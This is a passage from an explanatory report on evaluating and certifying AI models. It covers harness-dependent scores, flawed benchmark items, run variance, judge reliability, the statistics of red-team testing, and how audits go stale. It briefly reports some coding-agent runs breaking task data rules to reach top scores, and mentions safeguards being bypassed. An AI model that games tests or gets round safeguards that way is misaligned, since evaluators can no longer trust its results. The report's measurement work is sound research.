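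Sol had shown a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once OpenAI kept its reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra make the result easy to believe.

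Comparing scores from different harnesses can create an apparent change in a model or exaggerate a real one. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, so its lead over Sol was still very large but smaller than those reports suggested.

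ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, because the Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies and the Provider Adapter is closer to how people use the model. A certificate needs to name the harness as well as the model version, because the score depends on both. If the concern is misuse, evaluators should also test the model with the strongest harness they can build, since an attacker can choose which harness to use.

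### Faulty test items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. Of the audited problems, 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For instance, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description did not mention, so correct solutions that used a different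 name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never requested.

OpenAI audited only the problems on which faults were most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If all of them were impossible to solve fairly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to tell a better model from a worse one.

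A second problem, leaked answers, raised scores. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, which means that material was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. Because the faulty tests lowered scores while the leaked answers raised them, a score could look stable even as both errors grew. Running the benchmark another 64 times would not reduce either error.

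### Two versions and ten runs each

Small samples cause a more familiar kind of uncertainty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (a version saved during the model's development) finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had finished it in 6 of 10.

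The success rate doubled, but the exact binomial 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the later one, so both results are compatible with any true rate between 26% and 65%. If both checkpoints finished 45% of the time, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes in about 26% of comparisons. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for samples this small, gives a p-value of 0.37, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

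Ten runs of each checkpoint are therefore too few to establish that the model changed. Evaluators would need about 42 runs of each to distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 60%, if they accept a 20% chance of missing the difference. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per attempt, so the extra runs would be expensive.

Other evidence suggests that the improvement was real. The newer checkpoint also completed 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a harder simulation that the earlier one had never finished. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls the version that Anthropic released to its partners "much stronger" than the early one. A certifying body can reasonably combine such evidence, but it should not present the doubled success rate as proof of improvement. AISI's count of completed steps is also more informative than a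 pass or fail result. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of 32 steps, so most of its failed attempts probably still got far into the network.

### How much identical runs differ

Evaluators can measure chance variation directly by running the same agent many times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) combined three models with two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because the computers that run the models still introduce tiny differences.

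Small differences can grow quickly over a long task. In one pair of runs at the zero setting, the model produced the same 93 tokens and then chose slightly different words for its next step. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

A standard deviation describes how far individual runs typically fall from their average. To compare two models, evaluators need roughly 16 × (standard deviation / gap)² runs of each. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Half the gap needs four times as many runs, as these estimates show:

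| Study | Comparison | Difference to detect | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Agents on SWE-bench Verified | 2 percentage points | 9 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Agents on SWE-bench Verified | 1 percentage point | 36 |

Those numbers apply to a benchmark of 500 problems, which averages out some of the chance variation. On a single task, runs can vary much more relative to the differences between the systems being compared. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights. They ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each. The standard deviation within a typical pairing was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. When they compared two agents using the same model on three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the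 time. Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

Cheating also affected these results, but in a different way from Sol's. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Removing those ten hardly changed the differences between averages, but it lowered the best score considerably. A certifying body that looks only at the best or worst run should therefore first check whether that run broke the rules.

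The number of runs needed to confirm a difference also depends on the benchmark. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examined methods for automatically improving agents and found that the median gap reported in nine papers was 3.4 percentage points. Confirming a gap of that size would take 5 independent runs of each method on a spreadsheet benchmark but 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Confirming a gap of 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench would take 181 runs of each method.

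Much of this variation comes from a limited number of tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range model five times and found an average quality score of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. The model passed 15 of 32 scenarios every time and failed one every time, but its results on the other 16 varied. Most of the variation in the overall score came from whether the model finished the task, not from the automated judges' marks. Evaluators with little money could concentrate repeat runs on the scenarios where results vary, as long as they don't report the failure rate there as the model's overall rate.

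### When automated judges disagree

Many tests have no simple pass or fail, so evaluators ask another AI model to judge the output. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) presents a system similar in form to a certificate, which gives a specific release of an AI agent a level from 0 to 7 "stripes". AI judges rate 40 capabilities, such as whether the agent can stop itself from running forever, and fixed rules turn their ratings into a level.

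When the judges assessed the same evidence again, 27 of 30 agents got the same level, but when the judges saw different evidence, only 11 of 22 did. The choice of files therefore affected the levels more than the judges' own inconsistency did. In its main assessment, the system could not decide a level for 12 of the 30 agents because the judges had not seen the necessary files. This is better than guessing, although the trial was early and Naik and colleagues revised the rules after seeing the first results.

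Simple agreement can make judges look more reliable than they are. If 97% of outputs are harmless, two judges who almost always answer "harmless" will agree most of the time without examining anything. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the statistics that Naik and colleagues use, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges assess 100 outputs from Larch, the invented model with grade B. They both call 94 harmless and 2 harmful, and they disagree about 4. They agree on 96%, but alpha is only about 0.48, because two judges who rarely say "harmful" would disagree on only about 8% by chance. If they instead both called 48 harmless and 48 harmful, they would still agree on 96%, but alpha would be about 0.92.

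Alpha can be low merely because one answer is very common. Naik and colleagues therefore report it alongside simple agreement on the decisions that set a level and another index less sensitive to common answers. For a safety test, it would also help to report how often the judges agree on the outputs that at least one of them called harmful. In the first Larch example, they agreed on only 2 of 6 such outputs.

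Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy. Naik and colleagues point out that agreement among judges from one model family cannot replace agreement with people, and they cite several 2025 studies that give reasons for caution. Crupi and colleagues found that AI judges' verdicts on code agreed only weakly with the results of running it. Wang and colleagues found that judges comparing two answers often changed their verdict when the order changed. Ahmed and colleagues' results were more encouraging. On some of their ten annotation tasks, models agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, but on others they did much worse.

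### What more runs can fix

Averaging over more runs reduces chance variation at a known rate. If the standard deviation of single runs is 1.5 percentage points, it falls to 0.5 points for the average of 9 runs and 0.25 points for the average of 36. Averaging reduces some of the judges' inconsistency in the same way.

Repeating the same items does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from choosing those items. Suppose Larch's true harm rate is 2%, but the rate differs between requests with a standard deviation of 10 points, because most requests are safe and a few are risky. Testing 50 requests four times each gives a standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate) of about 1.6 points. Testing them 40 times each takes ten times as many attempts and only lowers the error to 1.4. Testing 200 different requests once each lowers it to 1.0, with the same number of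 attempts as the first design. When METR enlarged its suite by a third with new items, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

A faulty scorer, an unsuitable harness, a mistaken analysis or a disputed treatment of cheating affects every run in the same way, so more runs only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Evaluators can reduce some of these problems by retesting the originally certified version alongside the current one, with the same items, scorer and harness. An error that affects both versions equally then cancels out of the difference between their scores. It remains in each score, however, which matters if a certifying body compares that score with a fixed limit.

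Even a well-run comparison's results may not hold outside the test. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran every pairing 52 times and scored each run on a million flights. When they tried the same programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement remained.

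## Red-team tests: how much one clean or failed result proves

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find out whether it will do something harmful. The attack can be a benchmark, which is a fixed list of harmful requests, or a campaign in which an expert keeps changing tactics until one works. A certifying body that relies on these tests has to decide how much weight to give a clean result or a single failure.

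*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives formulas for both. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group, and posted the paper as a preprint in July 2026. No journal or conference appears to have reviewed it. The mathematics is simple and easy to check, and a revised version corrected two sample sizes by one prompt each. The assumptions behind the formulas are more open to doubt than the arithmetic.

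### What a clean test proves

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the result if the model is unsafe) / (probability of the result if the model is acceptable)

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. A ratio of 10 makes the odds that the model is unsafe ten times higher, and a ratio of 0.1 makes them ten times lower.

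Suppose that an unsafe model has a harm rate of u and an acceptable model has a lower rate, a. The unsafe model gets through one prompt without harm with probability 1 − u. If the prompts are independent, it gets through all n of them with probability (1 − u)^n. For the acceptable model the probability is (1 − a)^n, and dividing one by the other gives:

likelihood ratio of a clean test = ((1 − u) / (1 − a))^n

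Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a widely used benchmark of 520 harmful requests. If u is 1 in 1,000 and a is half that, the ratio is 0.77. A certifying body that began with even odds would still put the chance that the model is unsafe at 44%. If u is 1 in 100 and a is half that, the ratio is 0.07 and the chance falls to 7%. A clean test therefore proves less as the harm gets rarer, because an unsafe model becomes almost as likely to pass as an acceptable one.

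False certification happens when a model gets a level after a clean test even though its true harm rate is too high. If the harm rate is p and the test has n prompts, the probability of false certification is (1 − p)^n. The same formula gives the chance of missed degradation when the test is used to decide whether a model keeps its level. The table shows this chance for three real test sizes. The smallest, 313 prompts, is the size of the StrongREJECT benchmark, and 2,100 is the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined.

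| Number of prompts | True rate 1 in 100 | True rate 1 in 1,000 | True rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| Prompts needed to get below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

About 300 prompts are enough to test for a harm that occurs once in 100 attempts. A harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many prompts, so existing benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms but far too small for rare ones.

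If n attempts produce no harm, the rule of three puts the true harm rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This limit is the harm rate at which n attempts would all come back clean only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 0 harms in 520 prompts, the limit is about 0.57%, or 1 in 174.

Grade B for Larch, the invented coding model, allows a harm rate of 2%, so a clean run of 520 prompts would comfortably support that grade. If a certificate covering help with chemical weapons allowed a rate of only 1 in 10,000, the same run would be consistent with a rate almost 60 times that limit.

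For some harms, no feasible benchmark is large enough. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical limit and again compares a harm rate with half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even a clean run of 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is this rare, since nobody has good measurements for the worst ones. But where a danger might be this rare, Kaur wants developers to stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence.

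### What one failure proves

If exactly one of n prompts produces harm, the likelihood ratio is:

likelihood ratio of one failure = (u / a) × ((1 − u) / (1 − a))^(n − 1)

The first factor pushes towards "unsafe", and the second pushes back because all the other prompts were harmless. These are the results for 520 prompts when the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one:

| Unsafe rate | A clean test favours | One harmful output favours |
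|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | acceptable, 1.03 to 1 | unsafe, 1.9 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | acceptable, 1.3 to 1 | unsafe, 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 in 500 | acceptable, 1.7 to 1 | unsafe, 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | acceptable, 14 to 1 | acceptable, 7 to 1 |

A clean test is stronger evidence than one failure when the unsafe rate is above about 1 in 750, and weaker when the rate is below that. This threshold depends on the size of the test and falls to about 1 in 144,000 for a benchmark of 100,000 prompts.

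In the last row of the table, a single failure favours the acceptable model. In 520 attempts, a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 should produce about five harmful outputs, and the acceptable model between two and three. One harmful output is fewer than expected from either, so it is more likely to have come from the acceptable model. Kaur writes that a clean test at this rate provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This is correct about the amounts, but both results favour the acceptable model. A single failure counts against the model, but less strongly than a clean test counts for it, only when the unsafe rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

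These figures are a poor basis for revoking a level after one failure. A single failure multiplies the odds that a model has the unacceptable failure rate by at most u/a, which is 2 in every row. If a body was testing whether a model's failure rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and started out 95% confident in the lower rate, it would still be about 92% confident after one harmful output in 520.

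One failure means much more when the certified rate of harmful outputs is far below the unacceptable rate. If the certified rate is 1 in 100,000 and the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, one harmful output in 520 favours "unsafe" by about 60 to 1. The body's confidence that the model is safe would drop from 95% to 24%. A rule about single failures therefore makes sense only if the certificate states both rates.

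The evidence needed also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Under Kaur's rule for releasing a model, if an unsafe release is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the odds of danger should be below 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, that takes a clean run of 915 prompts when the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, and 9,204 when it is 1 in 1,000. By the same reasoning, a certification body would withdraw a certificate once the chance of danger passed about 1%. Weak evidence could push the chance that high, so this threshold suits a suspension better than a revocation.

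### Rare harms and impossible ones

One reproduced failure would disprove a certificate's claim that Larch cannot write working malware, but it would be compatible with a claim that Larch does so in fewer than 1 of 1,000 attempts. Similarly, Amazon's report on Fable 5 showed that people could get past a safeguard, but not how often an attempt would succeed.

When the claim is that a model cannot produce a harmful output, the strength of a failed test as evidence depends on how reliably evaluators can confirm the failure. If their checks would wrongly confirm a harmful output 1% of the time, a confirmed failure favours "capable" by up to 100 to 1. A clean test has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on the same question, because a model that produces harmful outputs only rarely would probably pass too. Kaur warns against comparing a ratio for whether a harmful output can happen with a ratio for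 how often it happens. A failure seems eighteen times as informative as a clean test in one comparison that mixes the two questions this way.

In *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly argues that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot provide concrete assurances that a model is safe. A certifying body should therefore be very reluctant to use red-team tests to certify that a model "cannot" do something. If it does so, it has to accept that one good counterexample will end the certificate.

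A failure can be hard to reproduce because a model's responses vary from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, running each request under 20 combinations of randomness settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts (refused, partly answered or answered) on different runs. Some of this variation came from the scoring, since two AI judges agreed on only 89% of the labels, and frontier models may be more consistent than these small ones. But even modest randomness complicates a re-test. If a prompt produces harm in 5% of runs, there is about a 60% chance that ten repeats will produce none, and evaluators need 59 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it again. A few clean repeats therefore do not show that the first failure was a mistake, especially if it was reliably logged.

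A model that produces a harmful output once in 100,000 requests will produce about ten a day if it answers a million similar requests daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such rare failures from tests in which none had yet appeared. They estimated each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour on any one run, instead of recording a pass or a fail. This gives more information because two prompts can both pass a single trial when one has a 1% chance of failing and the other has almost none.

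Jones and colleagues then used the ten prompts with the highest probabilities to extrapolate how much worse the worst prompt would be in a larger set. The extrapolation works because −log(−log p), where p is the worst prompt's elicitation probability, rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error over all their test sizes was a factor of about 50, so some other forecasts were far off. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the test prompts, so it is of little use for predicting the success of attackers who adapt. Even so, a certifying body could use it to distinguish a clean test with several near misses from one with none.

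### When the prompts are not independent

Kaur's formulas treat every prompt as a separate trial, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each family, and ρ measures how strongly results within a family are correlated, from 0 for no correlation to 1 for identical results. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit after a clean test then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

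Published results often omit the information readers need to make this correction. In one of Kaur's examples, Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts produced at least one harmful response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but not the share of all responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

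If an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each one on the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial. A second trial requires another operator to start again without the first one's notes. One campaign can still be stronger evidence than hundreds of fixed prompts. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break Larch, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 9 to 1 in Larch's favour, and if it succeeds, the ratio is 9 to 1 against.

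If the team is so skilled that it also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its success against Larch has a ratio of 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence that Larch is worse than an acceptable model. This calculation quantifies Anthropic's objection that narrow jailbreaks exist for every model. Evaluators would have to run the same campaign against reference models, including one known to be dangerous, to learn the two success rates. Kaur found that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

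### Who decides that an output is harmful

A harm rate also depends on the scoring rule. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five contained an original definition of harm. Most used definitions from earlier papers or left the definition to an automated scorer. Wan and colleagues then applied eight scorers from those papers to identical outputs.

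One scorer judged 1.9% of 520 Llama-3 responses harmful and another judged 7.7% harmful, so the model would have passed Larch's 2% limit under the first scorer and clearly failed it under the second. The first scorer also rated Llama-3 safer than Llama-2, while the second rated it less safe. Human labels showed little difference between the two models. Even a single scorer's harm rate depended on the cutoff. On a scale from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a harm rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

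One person provided all the human labels, and both models are old and small, so the size of the effect on frontier models is uncertain. But *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability in automated security scanners, whose vulnerability scores varied by up to 33% in either direction depending on the scorer.

The eight scorers agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses from the two models. They disagreed on the other 112, including 39 of the 48 that the human annotator had called harmful. Some disagreements were errors, as when one scorer flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Many of the others came from different definitions of harm. A simple scorer counts any response without a refusal phrase as harmful, even an obviously absurd fake news story, while a stricter one counts only text that could plausibly hurt someone.

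Scorer errors are especially damaging when real harm is rare. Suppose a scorer flags 90% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones. If the true harm rate is 0.1%, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, and roughly 11 of every 12 flagged outputs will be harmless. A single automated flag is therefore weak evidence until a person with the right expertise has checked it. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator who can tell whether code works may not be able to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

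If a body keeps the scoring rule fixed, the formulas describe only the harm that the rule counts. Changing the rule to count partial help as well as complete instructions can make a test more useful, because the test will record more events and so need fewer prompts. The certificate would then have to set its limit in terms of partial help.

### Test items and real use

A clean test puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for requests like those in the test. If a model is dangerous only when users write in a language the benchmark leaves out, the benchmark will miss the danger no matter how many prompts it contains. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests from a public collection of conversations. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Those requests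 came from ordinary use, and the benchmarks might be closer to what real attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question.

Unsuitable prompts can also create false failures. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a set of 160 "harmful" prompts that other researchers had used to compare models. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts in the political activities category would clearly lead a model that complied to break OpenAI's policy. A model that answered all ten helpfully would look very unsafe though it had done little wrong.

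### Comparing attack success rates

Researchers often compare attack success rates, the share of attempts that a scorer counts as successful, to argue that one model is safer than another or that a repair has worked. In a position paper at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that such a comparison is sound only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and both tests measure it accurately.

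Their main example compares two ways to attack the model Llama 2, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one for scoring, while the second generated only one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful response, so the gap may come more from the number of attempts than from a better method. In their own experiment, repeating each ordinary harmful request 50 times at a high randomness setting succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best specialised attack in an earlier study reached 88%, although with a different scorer.

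Using the same scorer for two models does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each produce harm half the time and a scorer that is 80% accurate on both. The scorer tends to miss harm in one model and raise false alarms about the other, so the measured harm rates are 46% and 60%.

Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal. Kaur comes closest, calling this and related critiques "absolutely correct" but rejecting the conclusion some people draw from them that benchmarks are nearly worthless. A certifying body avoids part of the problem if it compares a model with a fixed limit rather than with another model. It still needs an accurate scorer and suitable prompts, and Wan and colleagues' later experiment shows how much the scorer alone can change the result. The critique does little to weaken a single reproduced failure as evidence, since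 Chouldechova and colleagues accept red teaming as an "existence proof" that a behaviour is possible.

Re-tests are more vulnerable to measurement error because they compare a model before and after a repair. An earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, 2024), advised that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time. That is too strict if evaluators test the old and new versions side by side under the same conditions. But a repaired model may refuse in a new style that the scorer misreads, making the repair seem better or worse than it is. Evaluators can check for this by having people label a sample of outputs from each version and calculating the scorer's error rates separately for each.

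## Certificates that lapse when the model changes

A certificate describes the model that evaluators tested. But most customers use a model on its provider's servers, where the provider can alter or replace it without changing its name. A sound evaluation can therefore go out of date without anyone noticing. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to commission independent bias audits of AI hiring tools, and each result counts as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether such a result lasts that long. The study measured fairness, but harm rates depend on the provider's decisions in the same way.

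### A fairness audit repeated a year later

Facchini asked language models to act as a venture capital fund. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Founders differed only in their university and in their name, which signalled gender and origin. A full run took 5,400 requests per model. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

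The first round covered OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Large 2411. A year later, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service. Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service that Facchini used. The second round added newer models from all four developers, as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

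The GPT-4.1 model name and prompts were identical in both years. Facchini compared nine effects, such as the extra money that went to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua. This advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for founders with French names disappeared. Together, the nine effects changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test, so the evidence shows that the overall pattern changed but not which individual effects did.

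A third run, five weeks after the second, showed how much the results varied over a short period. The elite advantage was 0.38, and none of the nine effects had changed detectably. For four of them, the change over the year was at least four times the change over the five weeks.

The result has weaknesses, most of which Facchini discloses. The 2025 responses do not include the model version that produced them, so only the saved test code links them to GPT-4.1. Facchini also chose the hypotheses after collecting both years' data. Even if the change is real, OpenAI could have altered the software that runs the model or substituted another model, and it is impossible to tell which from the outputs.

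The study does not establish how long an audit stays valid. GPT-4.1's 2025 result was out of date by September 2026, but it could have expired in any month between. Over the later five weeks, three of the six models showed no detectable change, and Google had replaced a fourth. Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17. Only the first change passed the strict test. Facchini ran each model only twice that autumn and could not tell whether Fable 5.1 had really changed or merely varies a lot between runs.

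The direction of the bias lasted much longer than its size did. Elite founders did better in all sixteen runs on the main pitch, including those on the newer models. Facchini therefore suggests auditing a whole class of models for such properties. That would help a regulator find out whether a problem is common, but a certified safety level depends on how large the problem is in one particular model.

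DeepSeek's newer model also shows that a problem can shrink on one measure while growing on another. Among founders who received money, the elite advantage fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, but the gap in the share of founders funded grew from 7 percentage points to 33. A re-test of the amounts alone would have shown an improvement. Similarly, a coding model could stop deleting files and start overwriting them, and a test that counted only deletions would miss the overwriting.

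### What providers promise

Facchini also read the public documentation and terms of the five developers and Together AI in October 2026. Their stated notice before retiring a generally available model ranged from six months to none.

| Provider | Stated notice | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months' notice |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months' notice |
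| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still available |
| Google | None stated for stable versions | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months' notice |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: only a removal date published |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice that their policies describe. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for the short notice on GPT-4.1. Notice periods mostly appear in documentation that the provider can edit at any time. None of the public contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, although large customers may negotiate better terms. One person coded the documents with help from a language model, so a second reader might classify some passages differently.

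Notice of retirement also doesn't cover smaller changes. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. On 8 October, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but customers can't tell from the model's responses. An audit of 3.7 Flash from September would describe a model that customers can no longer reach by that name.

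Anthropic promises that a fixed model name will keep referring to the same model, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. When Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) were unchanged, but it had a new classifier and refused more requests. Anyone who checked only the weights would have missed the change. A certificate therefore has to identify the whole system that answers customers, including its filters and settings.

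### Changed model or changed measurement?

When a score changes, evaluators first have to find out whether the model or the test changed. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) encountered both kinds of change in one project, reported in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*. They played recordings of children under 13 to AI models that accept audio and asked how old the speakers were. A product could use such answers to decide which users need protections meant for children.

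At first, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated an average age of 36.8 for children whose true average was 7.4. The error came from a software library on the researchers' side that encoded each recording twice, so Gemini received an unreadable string and made up an answer. With a newer version of the library, Gemini's estimate for one seven-year-old fell from 48 to 7. The team had spent months testing other explanations, such as background noise, but every experiment sent its audio through the same broken library.

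Then OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview partway through the project and replaced it with gpt-audio. The old model had refused to say whether a child was over 13 in 94% of attempts. On the same recordings, gpt-audio refused every time, and when asked for an age it often requested the clip it had already been sent. A product using gpt-audio would have made no errors if it treated a refusal as "child" and would have been wrong every time if it treated it as "adult". Stewart and colleagues could not rule out a second transmission fault, so the replacement may not fully explain the change. They advise evaluators to report the software versions, the exact name of the endpoint (the online address that received the requests) and the dates of testing.

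With these records, evaluators of Larch, the invented coding model, could first re-run January's test on a stored copy of version 2.1. If the score differs from January's by more than ordinary run-to-run variation, something in the measurement has changed. They could then run the stored copy and the current service side by side, on the same items and with the same scorer and harness.

| Stored copy compared with its January score | Current service compared with stored copy | Likely explanation |
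|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | The model or its settings changed |
| Different | Same | The measurement changed |
| Different | Different | Both changed |
| Same | Same | No change detected |

Finally, they should repeat the comparison on later dates. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite advantage rose from 0.27 in the first half of one run to 0.42 in the second, so a difference measured on one day may not last.

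Side-by-side testing can miss a fault that affects both models. If Stewart and colleagues had sent an old and a new model through the broken library, both would have received nonsense, and the comparison might have shown no difference. Evaluators therefore need some items with known answers to confirm that the test works. They also need a stored copy of the certified model, which outsiders can keep only if the developer releases the weights. For other models, the provider has to keep the certified version running or let the certifying body hold it. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists, but preserving them does not by itself give evaluators access. The copy also has to run on the original software and settings, or it may behave differently.

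### Sustained change in testable terms

A certificate can use these checks to define sustained change as a result that meets four conditions:

1. Evaluators have recorded which version answered each request, together with its settings, the harness and the date.
2. In a side-by-side test, the whole confidence interval for the difference between the certified and current versions is beyond a margin that the certificate names.
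3. The result recurs on a second date with fresh runs.
4. An independent evaluation finds a difference in the same direction that also exceeds the margin.

Suppose Larch's certificate sets the margin at 1 percentage point. In 800 attempts each, the stored copy causes harm 16 times (2%) and the current service 40 times (5%). The 95% interval for the increase runs from about 1.2 to 4.8 points, so this comparison meets the second condition. With 200 attempts each and the same rates, the interval would run from about −0.6 to 6.6 points, and the result would be undecided.

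The second date and second evaluator protect against different mistakes. If one comparison wrongly finds an increase 2.5% of the time, two unrelated comparisons will both do so about once in 1,600 cases. The rate would be much higher if both used the same faulty scorer, so the fourth condition requires independence. These conditions take time to meet, so they suit revocation. A certifying body that sees one clear result can suspend the level while it checks the other conditions.

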